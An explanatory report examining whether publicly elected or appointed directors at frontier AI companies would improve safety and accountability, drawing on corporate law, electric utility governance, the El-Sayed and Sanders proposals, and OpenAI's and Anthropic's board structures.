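# Would Electing the Boards of Frontier AI Developers Improve Safety and Accountability?

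## What boards do, and the kinds of utility that voters control

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other companies, they answer to boards of directors, and the public has no vote on who sits on them. If the boards were elected, the public, customers or users would choose the directors, instead of shareholders or the sitting directors. Would that make the companies safer and more accountable to the people their products affect?

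The question entered American electoral politics in June 2026. Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed in Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) that voters elect, or public bodies appoint, just over half the directors at every frontier developer. Abdul for Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) gives the reason that such power "can't sit solely within the control of a few billionaires". OpenAI accepts part of this premise. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that democratic processes, rather than any single lab or company, settle how fast AI advances. But OpenAI had government rules in mind, and a government can regulate a company without choosing any of its directors.

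### What a board decides

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law is a reasonable guide to what a board is. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors either manage the company's business themselves or direct the people who do. At a large company they nearly always do the latter. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, they hire and dismiss the top executives and set long-term plans. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes principles of corporate governance, adds annual budgets, acquisitions, large capital spending and the company's "risk appetite", meaning how much risk, and of what kinds, it will accept in pursuit of its goals. At an AI developer, those powers would cover who runs the company, how to divide the budget between computing power and safety work, and whether to hold back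 a model because of a worrying test result.

Managers handle almost everything else. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and outside experts tell them. Directors should read such reports critically, but most of what they know about a hazard comes from managers, and this would be equally true of directors chosen by voters.

Boeing is a useful case because its products can kill people and a court has twice examined its board's conduct. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, stockholders sued the directors. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead (Zurn, 2021). At that early stage, the judge accepted the complaint's allegations that no board committee was responsible for overseeing airplane safety and that the committee handling risk attended mainly to financial risk.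 Boeing settled. It created a board committee on aerospace safety and promised to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

The same judge examined the reformed board five years later. According to Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the directors now discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In October 2023 the board approved $100 million to support a struggling supplier that built most of each 737 MAX. Meanwhile, managers dealt with lost tools, inexperienced recruits and defective fuselages. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because of poor manufacturing. A board can discuss safety regularly and fund it, yet remain far removed from the work where accidents start.

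### Whom directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. It has two parts. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, and forbids them to use their position for private gain. They also may not break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys it.

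Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the "business judgment rule", a Delaware judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. Failures of oversight are even harder to punish. Zurn dismissed the door-plug suit, and Wachtell Lipton (2026), a corporate law firm that welcomed the ruling, explained that even gross negligence is not enough to make directors liable, because they must have known that they were neglecting their duty.

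Because courts are this deferential, the practical check on directors is the power to replace them. In an ordinary Delaware company, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without cause. Electing the board would transfer some or all of this power to the public.

Letting voters elect directors would not by itself change whom directors must serve. Zurn acknowledged in 2021 that the primary victims of the Boeing crashes were the dead and their families, but the claim against the directors belonged to the company, for the billions of dollars that it and its investors had lost. A director elected by voters to an ordinary corporate board would presumably owe the same loyalty to the company and its stockholders as the other directors. The OECD advises boards not to behave as an assembly of representatives from different constituencies, even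 when particular shareholders have nominated some of the directors. A director who won election by promising caution could therefore be in an awkward position once caution cost the shareholders money. The business judgment rule eases this problem, since a director can often defend safety spending as good for the company in the long run, but it probably does not remove it. A serious reform would have to change directors' legal duties as well as how they are elected.

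### Why utilities, and where the comparison is weak

No frontier AI developer has had an elected board, so the evidence has to come from other industries. American electric utilities are an obvious choice, and El-Sayed's platform points to the state commissions that can veto major utility decisions. Utilities run power plants, high-voltage lines and local networks that few voters understand well, and their failures hurt people who had no part in the decisions. *Electricity* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a stable supply as critical to the economy and to public health. Some of the hazards are severe, including those of nuclear power. Figures in the American Public Power Association's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026) imply that utilities owned by their customers or by state and local governments together hold about 11% of the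 country's nuclear generating capacity, excluding federal plants.

Rural electric cooperatives have also held elections for a long time. In 1925 nearly 97% of American farms had no electricity, because private companies saw no profit in wiring them. Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act in 1936 to lend farmers the money to do it themselves. *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith 2026) recounts that the federal agency in charge drafted model state laws under which members would elect the board. By 1950 only about a tenth of farms lacked power. *Grassroots Democracies?*, a business history paper, concludes that public and cooperative utilities have lived up to the democratic ideal some of the time, and calls their record "inconsistent".

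The comparison between utilities and AI developers has serious weaknesses. A utility is usually a local monopoly, and its customers can't leave without moving house or generating their own power. If its board buys safer equipment, the customers pay for it and the utility survives. AI developers compete worldwide, so one that delays a model for safety may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. Utility technology also changes fairly slowly. The shift from coal towards gas, wind and solar has taken about twenty years, while AI models change from month to month, so a director could find last year's knowledge of little use.

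A utility also has an obvious electorate, the people in its service territory. An AI developer has users in most countries, and its mistakes could affect people who have never used its products. Public power utilities also tend to be much smaller. The American Public Power Association counts 1,998 of them, of which half serve 2,000 customers or fewer and only 30 serve more than 100,000.

Ownership may be the largest difference between these utilities and AI developers. Where Americans elect a utility's board, they or their local government also own the utility, and no outside shareholder expects a return. An AI developer with private investors and a publicly elected board majority would not fit any of the usual utility arrangements.

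### Who chooses the board, and who sets prices

The table shows four arrangements. Investor-owned utilities, which are private companies run for profit, appear twice because the members of the state commissions that regulate them may be appointed or elected. Most states appoint their commissioners.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the board | Who sets prices | Share of US customers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
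| Investor-owned utility, appointed commission | Shareholders | State commission that elected officials appoint | 66.2%, with the row below |
| Investor-owned utility, elected commission | Shareholders | State commission that voters elect | Included above |
| Public power district | Usually residents, by election | The district's own board | 15.0%, all public power |
| Electric cooperative | Customers, as members | The cooperative's own board, in most states | 13.2% |

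The shares come from the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities, which took them from federal data. The 15.0% includes city utilities, many of which have no elected board of their own, so the districts' share is smaller. Most of the remaining customers buy from power marketers, companies that resell electricity. The investor-owned share varies slightly with the counting method, and Smith gets 68% from a narrower customer total. By either count, about two thirds of American customers have no say in choosing their utility's board.

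Who sets prices matters as much as who chooses the board. In a district or a cooperative, the same directors decide what to spend and what to charge, and they answer to voters for both. At an investor-owned utility, shareholders elect the directors who run the company, while a commission limits the profit it may earn in exchange for its monopoly. In North Carolina, five appointed commissioners regulate Duke Energy, which serves about 3.4 million homes and businesses there. Where the commission is elected, voters have some control over a company's prices and profits but do not choose its directors. Neither elected boards nor commissions control the whole bill, because competitive auctions largely set the wholesale price of power in much of the country.

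The commissions mostly do not regulate cooperatives. According to Smith, only seven states could fully regulate how cooperatives served their members as of 2020. The reasoning is that customers who own the company and elect its board can protect their own interests. This reasoning depends heavily on the elections, and Smith argues that it fails because sitting directors have made them too hard for challengers to win.

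### Four measures

The cases can be compared on four measures, including turnout and capture. Turnout is the share of eligible voters who vote. When it is low, a small organised group can pick the board. Capture is control of a body by the interests it is meant to oversee, such as a utility's contractors, or by its own managers and incumbent directors.

Rates and reliability come next, and reliability has a standard index. The System Average Interruption Duration Index, or SAIDI, is the average number of minutes that a customer goes without power in a year, leaving out momentary flickers. Suppose a utility has 10,000 customers, and in one year a storm cuts off 2,000 of them for 90 minutes and a failed transformer cuts off 500 for 240 minutes:

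SAIDI = (customers cut off × minutes without power, added up over all outages) ÷ customers served

SAIDI = (2,000 × 90 + 500 × 240) ÷ 10,000 = 30 minutes

Hurricanes can cause most of the time that customers spend without power in a year. The average American customer lost 11 hours of power in 2024, nearly nine of them to major events, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Outages from other causes total about two hours in a typical year. Comparisons between utilities therefore usually leave out the worst days.

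On that basis, the American Public Power Association reports averages for 2024 of 1.2 hours for public power, 2.3 for investor-owned utilities and 4.0 for cooperatives. The association represents public power utilities, but the data are federal. Cooperatives come last even though all of them elect their boards, which would be odd if elections were the cause of the ranking. Geography probably explains much of it. Cooperatives own 42% of the country's distribution lines but deliver 13% of its electricity, so each customer depends on far more wire.

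Price comparisons need similar care. Cooperatives charged households the least per kilowatt-hour in 2024, at 13.5 cents, compared with 14.3 cents for public power and 16.8 cents for investor-owned utilities. Households served by cooperatives still had the highest average monthly bill, about $149, because they used the most electricity.

Safety investment, the measure that matters most for AI, is the money and staff an organisation commits and the delays it accepts to lower the risk of accidents. It has no index like SAIDI, so researchers have to piece it together from budgets, inspection reports and decisions to shut something down or hold it back.

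Safety, meaning fewer and smaller accidents, also has to be kept separate from responsiveness, meaning doing what voters want, because a more responsive board isn't always a safer one. The Congressional Research Service notes that ways to prevent weather-related outages exist but often cost more than carrying on as before. Voters pay for prevention in their monthly bills and may never notice the accidents it prevents, so a board that follows their wishes closely may spend too little on it. People who live beside a plant, however, may want more caution than distant shareholders would pay for. And a board that hardly anyone votes for might spend generously on safety because its engineers want to and nobody stops them.

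High turnout and low rates are therefore evidence of responsiveness, but only weak evidence of safety. SAIDI does not provide the missing evidence, because it mostly measures frequent, small failures, while concerns about frontier AI largely involve rare, large ones. A utility could supply reliable power for thirty years, at prices its voters liked, while running a reactor unsafely.

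## Proposals to put elected or publicly appointed directors on AI boards

An early proposal for a publicly elected AI board came from inside the industry, ten years before El-Sayed's platform. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't part of the effort, he would want to know why those involved got to decide what happened to him. According to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the convention that drafted the US Constitution.

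By 2023 Altman was describing a different arrangement. In a television interview he imagined governments and international institutions writing a document on what AI systems should and shouldn't do, which developers would follow. The companies would keep their own boards under that arrangement, but he still wanted wider control of the technology. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes him at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 warning people not to trust him or any single company, because the governance of AI "belongs to humanity as a whole". He added that OpenAI's board could fire him.

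OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. "The board did that," he said at Davos in January (Fortune, 2024). Storyboard18's *Not controlled by Microsoft, said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* also quotes him conceding that OpenAI had wanted to democratise control of advanced AI and "clearly got that wrong".

OpenAI held no election, but in 2023 it ran a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting the public's views. The company said in its call for proposals, which Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* quotes and criticises, that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who had advised the programme, wrote in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026 that it never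 came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the company, had asked in *Sam Altman, then and now* in 2024 what happened to the "wide swaths of the world".

### El-Sayed's plan

El-Sayed and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would both use the law instead of relying on the companies' goodwill. *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026) reported that by 9 June 2026 El-Sayed was calling for public ownership, while his rivals in the Democratic primary proposed guardrails. The full plan from his campaign, Abdul for Senate, reserves half the board seats plus one at every frontier company for directors who are "publicly appointed or democratically elected". On a ten-seat board, those six directors could replace the chief executive or hold back a model even if every other director objected.

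The plan would also change directors' duties. Every frontier developer would have to become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance the public interest against profit. Anthropic already is one. Every charter would also include a "first, do no harm" standard, so that profit could not come at the expense of public safety, civil rights or democratic integrity. These changes would partly address the problem of directors' loyalty to shareholders, but the two duties conflict. The duty to balance lets directors accept some harm in return for a large enough benefit, which the harm standard would forbid. A court would probably have to decide which governs.

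After their service, public directors could not go back to work for any major technology company, and the plan sets no time limit on the ban. This would remove one reason to favor companies that might later hire them. It would also deter many of the people who understand AI best, since joining a board could end their careers in the industry. A board with less expertise would have to rely even more on what managers told it.

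El-Sayed's campaign cites three precedents: Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor, the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve, and the state utility commissions. Voters don't elect a company's directors in any of them. Norway's influence over Equinor comes from owning most of its shares. The examples therefore support public appointment much better than election.

Appointment and election would produce different boards, though the plan treats them as interchangeable. Voters can hold an elected director accountable directly, if enough of them pay attention. An appointed director answers to the officials who made the appointment, so voters can object only by voting against those officials, in elections that usually involve many other issues.

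El-Sayed won Michigan's open Senate seat in November (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026) and takes office in January. His recent proposals lean more towards regulation. In October he added a ban on dangerous models and whistleblower protections (Common Dreams, *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*, 2026). In December he called for a pause on frontier research and a cabinet-level AI safety agency. Stanton's *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout* (2026) quotes him as wanting the public "to have a say", but quotes no demand about company boards.

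### Sanders's bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, and El-Sayed supports it. Under the bill, the public would get directors by becoming a shareholder, and nobody would vote for them directly.

The bill imposes a one-time tax of 50%, which companies pay in shares. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics, so it reaches well beyond the frontier developers. The shares must be new ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company can't simply hand over 50 of them. It has to issue enough new shares for the government to hold half of the new total:

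new shares ÷ (100 + new shares) = 50%, so new shares = 100

The company now has 200 shares, and the government holds 100. Someone who owned 10 of the original shares still has them, but they now make up 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company received no money for the new shares, so each original share is worth about half as much as before. If the company later issues 20 shares to its employees, it must issue another 20 to the government, which keeps the public stake at half. The tax applies to every class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes.

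A new federal body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the government's shares. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Five seats would be for people who have a background in, or represent the interests of, labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. At most four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

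The commission would then place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allow. Sanders's op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, written before the bill appeared, promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill might give the government more than half the seats, because other shareholders rarely all vote and a single holder of half the votes could often outvote them.

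The bill is clearer than El-Sayed's plan about whom the public directors serve. They must advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody can sue them for doing so, even when it costs the company money. This would remove the legal obstacle ordinary directors face in putting safety ahead of shareholders. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals, so a director who voted to release a risky model to keep the company solvent would have the same protection as one who voted to hold it back.

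Annual payments from the fund might also weaken public support for caution. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year, or about $350 billion, would give every American more than $1,000. The fund would not have to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so they would have to pay private shareholders about $350 billion as well. Voters who expected an annual cheque might come to want growth, as other shareholders do.

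The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better by then. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and are preparing many AI bills. President Trump could still veto the bill. He has shown interest in government stakes in AI companies, but Sanders described that approach to Columbia Gorge News as giving back "5% of our profits" rather than public ownership.

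### Objections to the government as a shareholder

The American Action Forum expects the government to use its shares for political ends rather than to benefit the company and its customers. Directors chosen by shareholders might go along with this for fear of retaliation. Sanders wants the commission to steer companies. He told reporters that its decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now", and that the public needs the power to refuse harmful developments.

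The bill's safeguards against partisan control are fairly weak. When one party holds the White House and both houses of Congress, that party's leaders draw up all the lists of candidates, its president chooses from them, and its members can hold four of the seven seats. The bill also doesn't stagger the five-year terms, so if the commissioners all started together, one president could replace most or all of them within a few months.

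Another worry is cronyism. A company with government directors might use them to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers might put more effort into their relationship with the White House than into their products. The bill addresses personal corruption: commissioners may not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. These rules don't address the government's own conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a government can't stay neutral towards companies that it partly owns while it also buys from them, investigates them and may prosecute them. This matters for safety because a regulator that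 fined a developer or delayed its model would reduce the value of the public's shares.

American Action Forum also objects to one shareholder having directors at every competing company. It describes such common ownership as generally illegal, which is an overstatement, since index funds routinely hold shares in rival companies. But Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, restricts the same person from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rivals compete. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the government's directors have the same five goals.

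However, the best argument for a common owner might be that it could coordinate some decisions about AI safety. A shareholder with directors at every American developer could ask all of them to delay risky models, so that none would lose customers to the others by waiting alone. The bill would probably prohibit this, because its ban covers even votes that merely have the effect of coordinating companies. Even if the bill allowed it, the arrangement would not include foreign developers.

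According to Leddy, DeHaven also sees the bill as a departure from the funds in Norway and Alaska that Sanders cites as precedents, because those governments already owned or controlled the resources behind their funds. Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI too, because the companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission. Someone could accept this argument about who deserves the wealth and still doubt that a federal commission would make AI safer.

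### Employees, councils and citizens chosen by lot

The public could gain some control without elections or a government shareholding. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* sets out measures AI companies could adopt themselves, such as giving employees more power. The biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks did this in 2021 by creating employee shares with ten times the usual votes. But AI employees often own valuable stock, and the Collective Intelligence Project warns that they can't always be relied on to act in the public interest.

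Its proposal for a stakeholder council is closer to an elected board. Experts and members of the public would take turns serving on the council, which could hold a seat on the company's board. The other directors could outvote the council's representative, but the council would at least learn what they knew. Another option is a golden share, which would let an outside organisation block specific violations of the company's mission. This might suit AI safety well because the holder could stop a dangerous release without running the rest of the business, but only if it learned of the danger in time.

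All these measures depend on companies agreeing to them, and investors may object. Investors pressured the online marketplace Etsy into abandoning its plan to become a public benefit corporation. A legal requirement like El-Sayed's would apply whether or not companies agreed.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas prefer citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot, as with a jury, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *We need to democratize AI*, they argue that OpenAI's board was so easily overruled in 2023 partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four directors had made a decision that affected the whole company and had given almost no reasons for it. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, Landemore restates their remedy, which is to replace the appointed directors with a global assembly or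 add such an assembly to the board. Greater legitimacy might not have saved OpenAI's board, since an assembly would have faced the same employees and investors.

Unlike an election, choosing people by lot requires no campaign spending, and a well-drawn sample includes people who would never stand for office or vote in a board election. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites nearly 600 cases of selection by lot in government over 20 years, including Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion that led to successful referendums. But voters made the final decision in those Irish cases, and the assemblies were not running a company. People chosen by lot also don't have to face voters afterwards, so the public can't punish them for a bad decision.

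A citizens' assembly could do only some of a board's work well. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that assemblies decide how much risk society should accept and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. It advises against having them diagnose technical failures, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. For emergencies, an assembly could set limits in advance and leave the response to officials. At an AI developer, citizens would decide how much risk the company should accept, and someone else would decide whether a particular test result exceeded that limit.

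The New Atlantis essay argues that democratic bodies probably can't do even this much for a new technology, because people can't deliberate well about problems they haven't yet seen. It describes an imaginary summit in 1712 on the first successful steam engine, where monarchs and peasants try to foresee the Industrial Revolution. The comparison was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now, because about a billion people use AI products every month and many of the problems have already appeared.

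Landemore has since proposed a faster but weaker plan, published in August 2026. It would start with an online consultation that AI companies run through their own products, followed by live online discussions, then national assemblies and a global one. The plan would produce a statement of principles that no court could enforce, and it would give the public no power over a company's board. She argues that the statement could gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

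### What the plans leave open

Of the two American proposals, only El-Sayed's allows for elected directors, and it leaves nearly all the details for later.

| Question | El-Sayed's plan | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the public directors? | Voters or public bodies, with no further detail | A seven-member federal commission |
| Who nominates? | Not specified | The president nominates commissioners from congressional leaders' lists |
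| How long is a term? | Not specified | Five years for commissioners, not specified for directors |
| Who can remove them? | Not specified | The president can remove commissioners for cause; no special rule for directors |
| Who pays for campaigns? | Not specified | No campaigns |
| What may they reveal? | Not specified | Reports on board activity leave out confidential company information |

The electorate is the hardest of these to settle. El-Sayed writes about Americans, while Altman in 2016 had much of the world in mind. An American electorate would exclude most of the people who use these products. An electorate of users would include them, but the company would hold the list of voters, and one person can open several accounts. If voters also had to elect six of the ten directors at each of five developers, they would have 30 seats to fill, mostly from candidates they had never heard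 of.

Whoever controls nominations could largely decide the result of a board election. Political parties would bring organisation and familiar labels, but also their disputes over unrelated issues. A screening panel could require technical knowledge, but many of the people who have it work in the industry. If sitting directors chose the candidates, the election might change very little.

Short terms would let voters respond quickly but give directors less time to learn the job. Without recall elections, which let voters remove someone before a term ends, the public would have less power over directors than ordinary shareholders usually have. But a company's allies could use a recall election to campaign against a director who had just delayed a profitable model.

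AI companies would also have a strong reason to spend money on elections to their own boards. Sanders has complained that talks with AI executives are already harder because their companies can spend against political opponents. Haven (2026) warns in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* that Congress has often given in to the industry's money and access. Board elections would attract less attention than congressional ones, so the same money would probably have more influence.

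Finally, public directors would need to see trade secrets and dangerous findings, such as a new way to break encryption. Because they could not describe these to voters, voters would have trouble judging whether a director had handled a serious hazard well. Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish a quarterly record of how it votes its shares. It also requires a yearly report on what commissioners do as members of company boards, but another clause forbids commissioners to sit on those boards. As drafted, the bill would not require the directors the commission appoints to explain publicly anything they did in the boardroom.

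## How AI developers' boards are chosen now, and how they have acted on safety

Publicly elected directors would replace or join directors whom a handful of people now choose. At Alphabet, Meta and xAI, the founders make that choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of it to separate bodies that are supposed to put the public ahead of profit.

### Who elects the directors

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have each issued a class of shares that carry ten votes apiece, and their founders kept most of them. A founder who owns a tenth of a company in ten-vote shares has 100 votes for every 90 held by the other shareholders, if their shares carry one vote each. As of 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 60% of Meta's. Shareholders at both companies vote on the directors every year, but the founders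 have enough votes to decide the result. Outside shareholders have no such vote at xAI, which SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through dual-class stock. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

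Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each. Those two shares determine who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the shares were sold, one lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9% and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

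The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at that company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so in the long run it would have the most power over the board.

The sitting trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect new ones to one-year terms. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. In October 2026 the Trust had four members: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The directors the Trust has chosen include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, appointed in April. These are experienced people, but few have worked on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the company's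 S-1 filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The Trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, lists seven board seats before the share sale, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the power to break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

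The documents also limit the Trust's power. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it influences decisions mainly through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't easily tell how easy it would be to dissolve the Trust.

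A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when this arrangement took effect in October 2025, but it appoints none of the directors. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. All but two of them also sit on the company's board, so the people who appoint and can replace the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves.

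| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who controls that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects a majority, shareholders the rest | Trustees, who elect their successors; seven co-founders for the other seats |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's directors, who choose their successors |

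### The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board in 2023 had about as much legal power as any elected board could expect. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that start-up investors usually insist on board seats in return for their money. OpenAI's investors had no seats. A nonprofit controlled the whole enterprise, and no shareholder could vote out the nonprofit's directors.

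On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company that day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only manager who knew about the firing in advance.

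Investors and employees began pressuring the board immediately. Fan and Nguyen recount that by 18 November, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. No deal followed, and on 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

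The same day, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen give an early count of nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees. Eventually, more than 700 of about 750 employees signed, including Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman.

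Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, and Bret Taylor, whom the employees' letter had requested by name, became chairman. Altman did not regain his board seat until later.

OpenAI's directors gave way, without being overruled in court or outvoted, because they could not run the company without its staff. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and the computing power to rebuild the company under another name. Many employees also owned equity in OpenAI, which would have been worth little if the staff left.

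Electing the directors probably would not have changed this. They already had the right to fire the chief executive, and winning an election would not have let them make engineers stay or investors keep paying. Elected directors could have refused to resign, but they might then have kept only the offices and some model weights while the same people built the same products at Microsoft, where the old board had no say over safety.

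A mandate from voters might have helped indirectly. Elected directors would have found it harder to fire Altman without giving reasons, and a detailed public explanation might have divided the staff or made Microsoft more hesitant. It might just as easily have failed, since many voters would have been ChatGPT users with no complaint about Altman. A law that applied to every developer, as El-Sayed's would, could have done more than the mandate, because Microsoft's new laboratory would eventually have needed public directors too. Employees could still have moved abroad or joined a company too small for the law to cover.

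The episode is better evidence about a board's power over a popular chief executive than about safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute what happened and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. A source cited by Fan and Nguyen described a cultural split between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, and Sutskever's side, which favoured the nonprofit mission. But the board never publicly identified a dangerous model or a safety rule that Altman had broken.

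### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. The plan could go ahead only if two state attorneys general did not object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Because OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit everyone, Jennings's office took its beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

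OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in 2025 under pressure from the two officials, who then negotiated with it over the rest. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms Jennings obtained, and OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains much the same terms. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it also kept the power to remove them. The memorandum doesn't call the removal power "sole", though, and *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, treats it as one that others may share.

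Under the most important term, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. At least on paper, this removes the conflict with directors' loyalty to shareholders, and does so without an election. It also goes further than the balancing the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

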